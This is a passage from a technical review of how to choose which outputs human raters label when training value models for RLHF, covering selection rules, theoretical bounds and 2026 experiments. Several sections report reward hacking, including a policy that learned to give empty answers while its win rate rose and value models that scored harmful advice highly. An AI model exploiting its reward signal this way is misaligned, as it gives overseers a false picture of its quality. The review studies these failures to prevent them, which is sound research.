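| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.81, 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The expected information from pair D is more than three times that from pair C, although variance scores the two equally and predictive entropy ranks D last. A rater's choice of the second answer in pair D is 19 times as probable under the members that give 0.81 as under those that give 0.99, so that one surprising answer would nearly settle which members are right.

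Information gain depends on a correct account of how raters make mistakes. If 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, some surprising answers would be mistakes, and the gain from pair D would drop by about half. Still, in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, information gain was the only one of the three rules that did at least as well as random selection with all five uncertainty methods they compared.

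Information gain also counts knowledge that nobody will use. Soares's imagined system, which spends its first week asking about wind patterns, could be following the rule perfectly. *Expected value of information* avoids this by counting an answer only if it would change what the system does:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)],$$

where $q$ is the query, $y$ the rater's answer, $a$ an available action and $R(a)$ its true reward.

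Suppose the system must choose between a bold plan and a safe plan that every member values at 4. The members that give 0.9 for pair B value the bold plan at 5, and the others value it at 1. Without asking, the bold plan's expected reward is 3, so the system takes the safe plan and gets 4. If it asks about pair B and the rater picks the first answer, the bold plan's expected reward rises to 4.6 and the system switches. If the rater picks the second, the system stays with the safe plan. The expected reward with the query is (4.6 + 4)/2 = 4.3, so the query is worth 0.3. If the safe plan were worth 6, neither answer would change the decision, and the query would be worth nothing even though it would still provide 0.53 bits of information.

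The rule can also undervalue a question because it measures the effect of only one answer at a time. If the safe plan were worth 4.7, a single answer could not make the bold plan look better, so the rule would treat the query as worthless. Two answers favouring the bold plan would raise its value to 4.95 and change the decision.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. For a policy in training, the "action" is the policy that results from further optimisation, so an exact calculation would require refitting the value model and retraining the policy for each possible answer to each candidate query. With 1,000 candidates and two possible answers to each, choosing one question would take 2,000 training runs.

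Developers usually send queries to raters in batches, but a rule that scores queries one by one ignores the overlap between them. Ten near-copies of pair B would each score 0.53 bits, or 5.3 in total, yet together they can yield at most 1 bit, because the only open question is which half of the ensemble is right. A good batch therefore needs questions that are varied as well as high-scoring.

### Where candidate queries come from

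A selection rule can only rank the candidates it is given. The simplest source of candidates is a fixed pool of existing outputs. Zhou and Biyik chose from 150,000 pairs of clips, all recorded before the first query. A pool is easy to search, but it contains few of the overrated outputs that the policy will learn to produce later.

Christiano and colleagues took candidates from the current policy instead. These on-policy data continue to reflect what the policy produces as optimisation changes it. But the policy must produce a bad output before anyone can label it, which could be unacceptable for a robot or an agent with access to real accounts.

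*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) proposed inventing the behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recorded experience, then searches for imaginary sequences of events that would make good queries. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the value model trains on the labels. The search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

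where $\tau$ is the imagined sequence, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the simulator and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. The term $J$ takes four forms in turn, so that the user sees behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, behaviour on which the value model is most uncertain, and behaviour most unlike anything already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to cross a map to a goal while avoiding a trap it almost never encountered in the training environment. Methods that could query only real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents never succeeded in the test environment. ReQueST could ask the user about states inside the trap without the agent ever going there. It also exposed an exploitable error in the value model, which had learned that moving up and to the right led to the goal and extrapolated that going past the goal was better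 still. The queries with the highest predicted reward therefore clustered in the far corner, where the user labelled them neutral.

The most useful objective depended on the task. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance in the navigation task and in a digit-recognition task. In a driving game, removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt most, because the recorded driving contained few examples of leaving the road. Novelty queries helped early in digit recognition but then became repetitive. The best level of realism also varied by task. Strictly realistic queries worked best in the driving game, while the navigation task required situations to which the simulator assigned low probability.

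Those experiments used simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with human contractors on a first-person task of collecting objects. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. Both studies needed a simulator good enough for people to judge what it showed.

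Queries can also be about the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Its designer, Alice, dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them because none of her test cases made the assistant choose one. The method offers her two reward functions, one that would book a \$6 overnight flight and one that would book an \$8 daytime flight, and her choice reveals the missing preference. The method picks its queries by information gain, and in simulations it often recovered the true reward function. Even queries about simple weighted sums were enough to infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

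Comparing two bad options is useful here because Alice's original tests showed only which option she thought best. But the method could ask only about properties on the designers' list of features, which already included overnight flights.

### What theory guarantees

Mathematical results on active learning give upper limits on how many questions a learner needs to ask, under certain assumptions about the problem. The simplest limit comes from the "Knows What It Knows" framework described earlier. Suppose a learner starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which is correct, and the answers it receives contain no mistakes. It predicts when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks when they do not. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most $N-1$ questions, however many cases it meets.

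A learner that can choose its questions may need far fewer of them. If it can always find a case that splits the remaining hypotheses in half, ten answers are enough to identify one hypothesis out of 1,000. When raters make mistakes, the learner cannot discard a hypothesis after one contrary answer, so it needs more answers.

For value models, most theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a learner that asks only when its uncertainty about a comparison exceeds a threshold. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer to a prompt and the next best. Halving the gap or doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by four.

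The square arises because small preferences are hard to detect. If two answers differ by 1 in score, raters pick the better one 73% of the time, and about 20 judgments put the majority two standard errors from an even split. If the answers differ by 0.1, raters pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 1,600 judgments.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, obtained a bound that takes account of how the gaps vary from pair to pair. Their learner has to decide which answer is better in every pair of a fixed collection. Its leading term is

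$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $z$ describes how the two answers in a pair differ, $\theta^*$ is the true set of weights, $\lambda$ is the share of queries spent on each pair and $H(\lambda)$ is the information those queries provide. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the square of its true margin, meaning the difference in score. A pair with a large margin can remain quite uncertain without anyone getting its order wrong.

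This suggests querying the pair with the largest value of *uncertainty minus estimated margin*. Suppose pair E has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2. Its order is clear, since the whole range from 1 to 5 is positive. Pair F has an estimated margin of 0.2, give or take 0.5, so its order is in doubt. Uncertainty alone would select E, but subtracting the margins gives −1 for E and 0.3 for F, so this rule selects F.

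A learner that ignores the margin can need far more queries. Zhao and Jun analyse $d$ unrelated pairs, where one has a small margin $\epsilon$ and the rest have a margin of 1. A learner guided by uncertainty alone needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ queries, because it keeps asking about every pair until the hardest is settled. Their rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 queries against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

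Choosing queries only by margin, meaning whichever pair is closest to a tie, also failed in a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The queries concentrated on the hard pairs, which all varied in the same way, so the model learned little about anything else. This rule did much worse than the other methods, including random selection.

Zhao and Jun also prove that their leading term is close to the best possible, though how close depends on how one-sided the choices are. If no true margin exceeds 3, meaning raters favour one answer at most about 95% of the time, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the matching quantity in the lower bound. If margins reach 6, the factor is about 50. The proof's confidence bound is valid only for questions chosen without regard to the answers they later receive, so the algorithm has to ask its main questions again at the end.

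These results hold only if the features are fixed, some set of weights describes people's preferences exactly, and no pair is truly tied, because no number of answers would settle the order of a tied pair. A real value model violates these assumptions. Trying to order every pair correctly also directs effort to near-ties, where mistakes matter least. The 1,600 answers in the earlier example would settle a choice between options that differ by 0.1 in true reward, while choosing questions by expected value of information would favour those with more at stake.

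### Blind spots that every member shares

The rules based on disagreement can detect an error only if some member of the ensemble does not make it. Write the score that member $k$ gives an output as

$$s_k = V + B + E_k,$$

where $V$ is the true reward, $B$ is an error common to all members and $E_k$ is the member's own error. The spread of scores reflects only $E_k$. Suppose that across outputs $B$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $E_k$ has one of 0.5. The average of five members is then off by about 1.02, but the measured spread is only 0.5. Using 20 members reduces the real error to 1.01 and leaves the spread at 0.5, so a larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

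Members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They learn from the same raters, so if those raters favoured long answers, every member will too. They usually start from the same pretrained model. When the members are heads on a shared network, they also take the same embedding as input. If that embedding barely distinguishes a correct proof from one with a subtle flaw, all 20 heads will score the two proofs about the same, whatever their random starting weights.

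Querying only where the model is unsure would miss the confident errors in *RewardUQ*, which became rarer only slowly as models grew. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence of such errors in *Helping or Herding?*, where policies still exploited ensembles because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies could still exploit them.

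Two sources of queries can catch an error that all members share, because neither depends on disagreement. One is ReQueST's search for the highest predicted reward, which found the overrated corner of the map. The other is a random sample of the current policy's outputs. Suppose all members overrate a kind of answer that the starting policy gives one time in 1,000. A developer who labels 1,000 random answers before training has a 37% chance of seeing none of that kind. If optimisation then raises its share to one in five, a random sample of 20 answers has about a 1% chance of missing it. A loop that queries only the pairs with the most disagreement could miss these answers throughout training, even as they become common.

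In either case, the person who sees the output has to recognise that it is bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* gives two examples of tasks where users may not be able to do this: managing a public transit system and planning a sequence of drug treatments.

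## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement did not reliably beat choosing them at random, and they left the search for a better rule to later work. Two 2026 experiments repeated the comparison with language models, with conflicting results. In one, training with chosen questions needed less than a tenth as many labels as standard training. In the other, choosing questions gave no consistent benefit and made each round of training take about 20 times as long.

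### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the positive result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, a simulated rater compared two responses. The rater was a value model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. They measured success by the *win rate*, the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

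The team compared four ways of training:

| Method | Source of responses | Pair shown to the rater | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Most recently retrained policy | Random | Full retraining every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy, 16 responses per prompt | Random two of the 16 | After every 64 labels |
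| Information-directed | Current policy, 16 responses per prompt | The two with the most disagreement | After every 64 labels |

The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 heads to the value model. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and the method selects the pair for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities vary most, which a rater then compares. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads disagreed most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Random selection would sometimes use a label on the second pair, where a rater's choice gives almost no information about which answer is right.

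Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that information-directed training reached with fewer than 20,000. Information-directed training both updates continually and chooses its questions, so this saving combines the two effects. Isolating the effect of choosing requires a comparison with online training, which draws the same 16 responses but asks about two of them at random. Information-directed training also uses a larger output network, but that network did not help the other methods. Its 100 heads are used only to choose questions, and a separate head provides the scores that train the policy.

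Online training did much better than offline training, and choosing the questions added a further gain. Asghari and colleagues plot these gains as curves but do not state how many labels online training needed to match the other methods. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided questions each bring "enormous gains". A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly describes periodic and plain online training as helpful but says they fall short of online training with chosen questions. The tenfold figure therefore overstates the effect of choosing questions alone. If online training alone had needed 50,000 labels, it would account for a fourfold saving and choosing questions for a further 2.5-fold.

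Some of the gain from online training comes from a fix to the training method. Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Those methods adjust the probability of a response in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that it beats the other response. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, so that two evenly matched responses both become slightly more probable. With the nudge, training stayed stable without a lower learning rate.

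The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where each method has its own constants $a$ and $b$. A larger $b$ means that the policy's losses shrink faster as labels accumulate. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be a little over twice as large for information-directed training as for offline training. The offline curve must also hold out to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

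Even the measured saving may not hold for human raters, because the experiment used a simulated one. The simulator picks responses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives, as the value model assumes, while human raters are less regular. The same simulator also labels the responses and evaluates the result, so a policy that learns to exploit one of its quirks gets credit for doing so. The paper deliberately omits some of the detail that another team would need to reproduce the experiment.

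### No consistent gain in smaller models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate value model, on comparisons of each model's own current responses. Each run used 10,000 examples from one of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. The simulated raters ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak value model, to GPT-5, and each also judged the models trained on its labels. The researchers ran each combination three times and published their code.

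The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the policy spreads its probability over many possible responses. From those prompts, it then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit scores. The random alternative drew pairs from the same current policy.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It won all six comparisons with judges from the GPT-5 family. The largest gap in those six was for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for harmlessness, which had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with chosen ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, random pairs gave win rates of 53% to 58%. Chosen pairs gave 49% to 52%, so the policy barely improved on its starting version. One cycle of choosing questions and training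 on the answers took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it. Ye and Benton also saw no gain from selecting samples.

The active rule did look better in some runs that were prone to collapse. Oh and colleagues tracked each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether it was losing general ability. With random pairs on the harmlessness task, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's average accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under a safety-trained judge called Beaver and by 12.4 points under DeBERTa. With chosen pairs, it changed by less than half a point under either judge.

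These averages come from only a few runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what three runs would give if one lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. If one of the six runs with that judge was going to collapse under either rule, it had an even chance of being in the random group. The pattern also reversed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained against DeBERTa to follow instructions, which lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. The active rule may make fragile training steadier, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

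The collapses also show that a high win rate doesn't guarantee good responses. In one Gemma run against the Beaver judge, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%, presumably because an empty response cannot be harmful.

### Choosing with one value model

Two other studies found gains over random selection with rules that need only one value model. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, used the policy as a second opinion. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the conflict over each response $y$ as

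$$\left|\frac{r(y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where $r$ is the value model's score, $\pi$ is the policy's probability, and each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a mean and standard deviation over the eight responses. Suppose a response scores two standard deviations above average, but its log-probability is one standard deviation below average. Its conflict score is 3. The method sends raters the prompts with high average conflict, provided that the value model and the policy also rank the eight responses differently.

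The researchers built a test in which both models had gaps. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy had learned about seven categories of harm and the 1-billion-parameter value model about eight, with only one category in common. One high-conflict response gave advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. Neither model had learned about environmental damage, and the value model gave the advice a high score.

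A larger model acted as both rater and judge, scoring responses for harm, where lower is safer. Optimising the policy against the original value model gave a harm score of 3.92. Adding labels on random responses lowered the score to −0.64, and adding the same number on high-conflict responses lowered it to −2.90. Random labels achieved two-thirds of the improvement that high-conflict labels did. On a helpfulness task, where higher is better, the corresponding scores were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36, and random labels achieved about three-fifths of the improvement. High-conflict labels beat an equal number of random labels in all 12 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three thresholds and two simulated raters.

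Those scores come from the strictest threshold, which selects the fewest responses. Liu and colleagues credit the rule for doing better with fewer labels, but random selection also improved with fewer labels. Its harm score fell from 2.29 to −0.64 when the threshold rose by one step. Having fewer random labels should not make a policy safer, so something else, perhaps variation between runs, also affects the scores. The design also favours the rule, because the two models had learned about mostly different harms, so a disagreement often pointed to a real gap in one of them. If both models made the same mistake, they would agree and the rule would miss it.

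Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, chose prompts instead of pairs. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used a fixed value model to predict, for every pair of responses, the probability that one would be chosen over the other. *Preference variance* is the average squared distance of those probabilities from 0.5, so it cannot exceed 0.25. It is low for "Are you an AI assistant?" because the responses are much alike. A value model that is completely sure of every choice can produce a high preference variance, so the measure does not capture reducible uncertainty.

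High variance should help because a policy learns little from responses that are about equally good. The researchers proved that, in direct preference optimisation, the largest update a prompt can cause is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance. This is a loose guide because cutting the variance to an eighth only halves the limit.

One experiment compared training on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half and the lowest-variance half. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the UltraFeedback dataset, the length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%, respectively. The high-variance half did at least as well as the random half in all 12 comparisons across models, datasets and benchmarks, but most of the gains were small compared with the standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

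Guo and colleagues also trained on the top tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts, using existing labels that they describe as human. The unadjusted win rate was 37.0%, against a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. The half-point difference is well within the error, but matching the full dataset would still mean that far fewer labels were needed. They did not train on a random tenth for comparison, so the result may only show that most of the labels were redundant.

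### Reconciling the results

The two 2026 experiments tested very different selection rules. Asghari and colleagues ask about pairs on which plausible value models disagree. Oh and colleagues ask about pairs with the largest difference, or margin, between the policy's implicit scores, which favours questions whose answers the policy already predicts confidently. If the scores differ by 3 and are well calibrated, the rater will confirm the prediction 95% of the time, and the answer carries less than 0.3 bits of information. Zhao and Jun's rule instead penalises large margins by subtracting the margin from the uncertainty. Asking about large margins can still expose confident mistakes, but Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they picked prompts by the largest score gap between any two responses. The resulting policies did worse than those trained on high-variance prompts in all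 12 comparisons.

A separate problem is that the entropy step can favor prompts with many possible responses, such as a request for a poem, even if nobody doubts which responses people would like. Choosing prompts by entropy also changes the mix of tasks on which the policy trains. Asghari and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and chose only between responses.

The choice of rule matters even among those based on uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results with double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible value models at random and asks about the response each rates highest. Theory gives limited help in choosing a rule for large networks. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many rules approximate the value model with a simpler function near its current weights, and that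 researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are.

A separate value model also lets each label affect more of the policy's training. For every pair that the rater judges, the online methods of Asghari and colleagues train the policy on eight ordered pairs, only two of which are the judged pair, once in each order. The value model's scores determine the other six pairs and how the policy learns from them, so a label that corrects the value model affects training on responses that no rater saw. Oh and colleagues trained their policies only on the judged pairs. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a value model, it did somewhat better than offline training but could not compete with their main method.

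The baselines differ too. The tenfold saving was measured against labels on the starting policy's responses, while Oh and colleagues compared their rule with random pairs from the current policy. They suggest that those pairs are already so informative that choosing among them adds little.

The number of labels may account for more of the gap. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples per run, and the saving Asghari and colleagues project grows with the number of labels. If their fitted curves also hold below 20,000 labels, the saving at 10,000 would be four- to fivefold relative to offline training, and the part due to selection would be smaller.

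The experiments also measure success differently, and a method that needs far fewer labels may show only a small gain in win rate. Suppose the formula for $w(n)$ holds with $b = 0.1$, and 10,000 labels give a win rate of 60%. A rule that made every label worth two would raise the win rate only to 62.7%, and one that made every label worth ten would raise it to 68.2%. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, as in many of the stable settings of Oh and colleagues, three runs per method cannot reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points. Their experiment could have missed the 2.7-point gain from a rule that halves the number of labels needed. This limit does not explain the result for the rule they tested, which fell more than 20 points behind random selection in one setting with a strong judge.

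### When to pay for selection

The evidence favours collecting labels on the current policy's responses before developing a rule for selecting questions. After that, selection is most promising when labels are expensive, the value model is separate from the policy, and many of the possible questions would give it the same information. Selection is unlikely to be worthwhile for a small run of direct preference optimisation with cheap automated labels.

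Despite the factor of 20, the extra computing time costs little compared with a specialist's labels. The additional 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 14 cents on a graphics processor that rents for \$3 an hour. If a specialist charges \$5 per comparison, a rule that saves one comparison per cycle saves far more than it costs. If an automated judge charges a tenth of a cent, the rule has to save more than 140 comparisons per cycle. Selection adds less computation when training already draws many responses for each prompt. The online methods of Asghari and colleagues draw 16 in any case, and the heads used to choose between them add less than 5% to the value model's parameters.

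Whichever selection rule a developer uses, they should also run the same training with random pairs from the same policy. If they compare selection only with offline training, they can't separate its benefit from that of fresh responses. If they compare it only with training that uses no extra labels, they can't separate its benefit from that of having more labels, which accounted for most of the improvement in the study by Liu and colleagues. The selected and random versions need the same number of labels and policy updates, and several runs each, because one collapsed run can determine how an average of three turns out. A judge that supplied none of the labels should compare the resulting policies, and a test of general ability should check for policies that give empty answers.

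A developer who cannot afford to train the policy twice can run a smaller test on the value model. The developer selects half of each batch of questions with the rule and half at random, then fits a separate value model to the answers from each half. Both models then predict raters' choices on new pairs from the current policy. These test pairs also have to be random, because pairs chosen for disagreement are unusually hard and don't represent what the policy normally produces. More accurate predictions would not guarantee a better policy, but if the chosen questions don't make the predictions more accurate, the developer has little reason to keep using the rule.

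## Updating the value model while training continues

Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs help only if the developer can use them to improve the value model and then the policy. In each round of this training loop, the developer must decide when to pause optimisation, which outputs to label, what to ask the rater for, how to refit the value model, and whether to resume the policy from where it paused or return it to its starting point. Two studies ran the loop for several rounds with a larger model in place of the human expert, which let the researchers track true reward throughout.

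### Two experiments with repeated updates

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and simulated raters built for such experiments. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their value models 70 or 160 million, and their simulated rater 7 billion. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the rater picked the better one. The researchers then refitted the value model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every configuration eight times, which is more than most such studies do.

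In the best configuration, the gap between the value model's scores and the rater's narrowed with every round, and the policy reached a higher true reward. Most configurations gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Average scores understate the remaining disagreement between the two models. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled both models' scores to the same mean and variance and compared the distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Even this comparison can miss errors, because two models could have the same distribution of scores but score individual answers differently.

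Ye and Benton used larger models and had the expert write a detailed critique of each output before scoring it from 0 to 100. In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In a second task, the smaller Anthropic model Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The value model was a weaker language model that also graded outputs in writing. The protocol follows the loop described earlier, with graded critiques in place of comparisons. The expert first grades a batch of the starting policy's outputs, and the developer adapts the value model to those grades by changing its prompt or fine-tuning it. The policy then trains until it begins to overoptimise, or for a fixed number of steps. The expert grades new outputs, the developer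 updates the value model, and the policy resumes training from its last checkpoint.

Ye and Benton tried two kinds of prompt. For one, a language model compared the expert's critiques with the weak grader's and wrote a rubric to bring them closer together. The other contained examples the expert had graded. These prompts recovered up to 35% of the performance gap on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert labels for stories and 30 times fewer for research plans. For stories, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer labels, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

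The 35% overstates how much the prompt-based methods helped Haiku 4.5. Its value model was already a much better grader with an ordinary prompt, and the expert's examples and rubrics generally did not improve on that. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### When to pause

The best time to pause training is just before true reward starts to fall. A developer with a simulated expert can watch for this point, but with human experts each check requires more labels. Ye and Benton paused their fine-tuned runs on a fixed schedule, every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 for plans. Overoptimisation starts at different times in different runs, so a fixed schedule will pause some of them too late.

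Some researchers use signs from the training run itself to decide when to update the value model. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, pause when the value model stops giving different answers different scores. They first trained a model on a fixed schedule that alternated between improving the policy and improving the rubric. In a test on 100 prompts, the share of prompts whose sampled answers all got the same score stayed at about 30% up to step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. The policy learns nothing from such prompts, because its updates depend on differences in score.

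Their method measures the share of prompts whose answers all score high with little variation, and switches to rewriting the rubric when that share stays above a threshold. It switches back when the rubric stops improving. It also checks whether the answers differ. If they differ but score the same, the rubric needs improvement, but if they are nearly identical, the policy is no longer producing varied answers and a better rubric won't help. The method beat the fixed schedule on all eight test tasks.

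Saturated scores are a different problem from overoptimisation, though, since a policy can exploit a value model whose scores still vary and rise. The method also uses no outside labels. It rewards new rubrics for keeping the old rubric's ranking of two answers and widening the gap between their scores, so if the old rubric ranked the worse answer higher, the new one will do so by a wider margin.

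A detector designed to catch exploitation of the value model comes closer to what the loop needs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when such a detector raised an alarm substantially improved a 7-billion-parameter model trained against an ordinary value model, and worked better than training with a KL penalty.

### Which outputs to label

Both studies label outputs from the current policy. Ye and Benton also tried choosing among these outputs by variance or disagreement, but this brought no improvement. Their value model was a language model writing critiques, so variation in its grades may have reflected noise more than gaps in its knowledge. With one or two runs per method, they could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, random sampling lets the developer use the same labels to estimate how good the policy is on average.

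Another option is to draw one side of each comparison from a fixed policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mostly pairs the current policy's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, which may be mediocre. If two outputs from an overoptimised policy share a fault, the rater's choice between them doesn't reveal it, but a comparison with the reference does. On a set of control tasks known for reward hacking, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

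The new labels have to come from outside the system. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested an image generator that serves as its own judge. With the judge frozen, its rank correlation with an external panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over training. The researchers then refreshed the judge every 2,000 steps on new images, but the judge had labelled these itself, so the labels gave it nothing new to learn. Agreement recovered after each refresh and then decayed again, and its peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

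### Written feedback and bare scores

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 100 at most 6.7 bits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that comparisons can hide how strongly a rater prefers one answer, and that different raters use a numerical scale differently. A written critique can also identify the fault. If a rater gives a story 40 because its ending contradicts its opening, the score alone doesn't show whether the rater objected to that or to the story's length, subject or vocabulary.

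To compare scores with full written critiques, Ye and Benton trained a value model to predict only the expert's scores. They gave it as many labels as the critique-trained model that used the most, starting with 20,000. In every round, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's on current outputs, but they diverged again after a few hundred more training steps. The value model trained on full critiques agreed with the expert for much longer.

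Ye and Benton also tested whether the expert's critiques work without scores. They showed the weaker model the expert's feedback on a story, had it use that feedback to write its own assessment, discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Feedback worked as well without scores as with them, recovering about 80% of the gap in both cases, so a human expert could write comments without scoring the stories.

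However, the written value model differed from the score-only model in two ways. It learned from richer labels, and it reasoned in words before grading each new story. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be what helps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others chose without reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in the reference judge's ratings than policies trained against the others.

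With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the judge that chose without reasoning peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a small follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive, so the result may not generalize.

The two studies differ in what the training labels covered. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges for correct verdicts and did not supervise the reasoning. A judge choosing between two options can pick the right one for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared language models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked the right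 answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for a model to guess the right one easily.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded judges both for reaching the right verdict and for making the same main points as the human critics. Both models they tested became more accurate than versions rewarded only for verdicts. This is better evidence that written feedback from people helps than Ye and Benton's experiment, where a language model wrote the critiques. However, Wang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy and did not evaluate a policy trained with them.

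Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train a second model on a small set of them, as does *EnGRICH* (2026). That model learns to assess critiques, then supervises the judge on a much larger set of examples where people chose an answer but wrote no critique. *EnGRICH* reports improvements on seven benchmarks. The saving depends on the second model recognising bad critiques of unfamiliar answers, and the value model itself gets this kind of generalisation wrong.

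### Refitting on old and new labels

By the fourth round, Wolf and colleagues had four sets of 1,000 comparisons, each from a different policy. They tried training the value model on the latest set, on all four sets pooled, or on a sample of 1,000 from the pool. All three options restarted the policy from its original version and used the same number of rater labels. Pooling requires only more computing, because the value models train on 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000.

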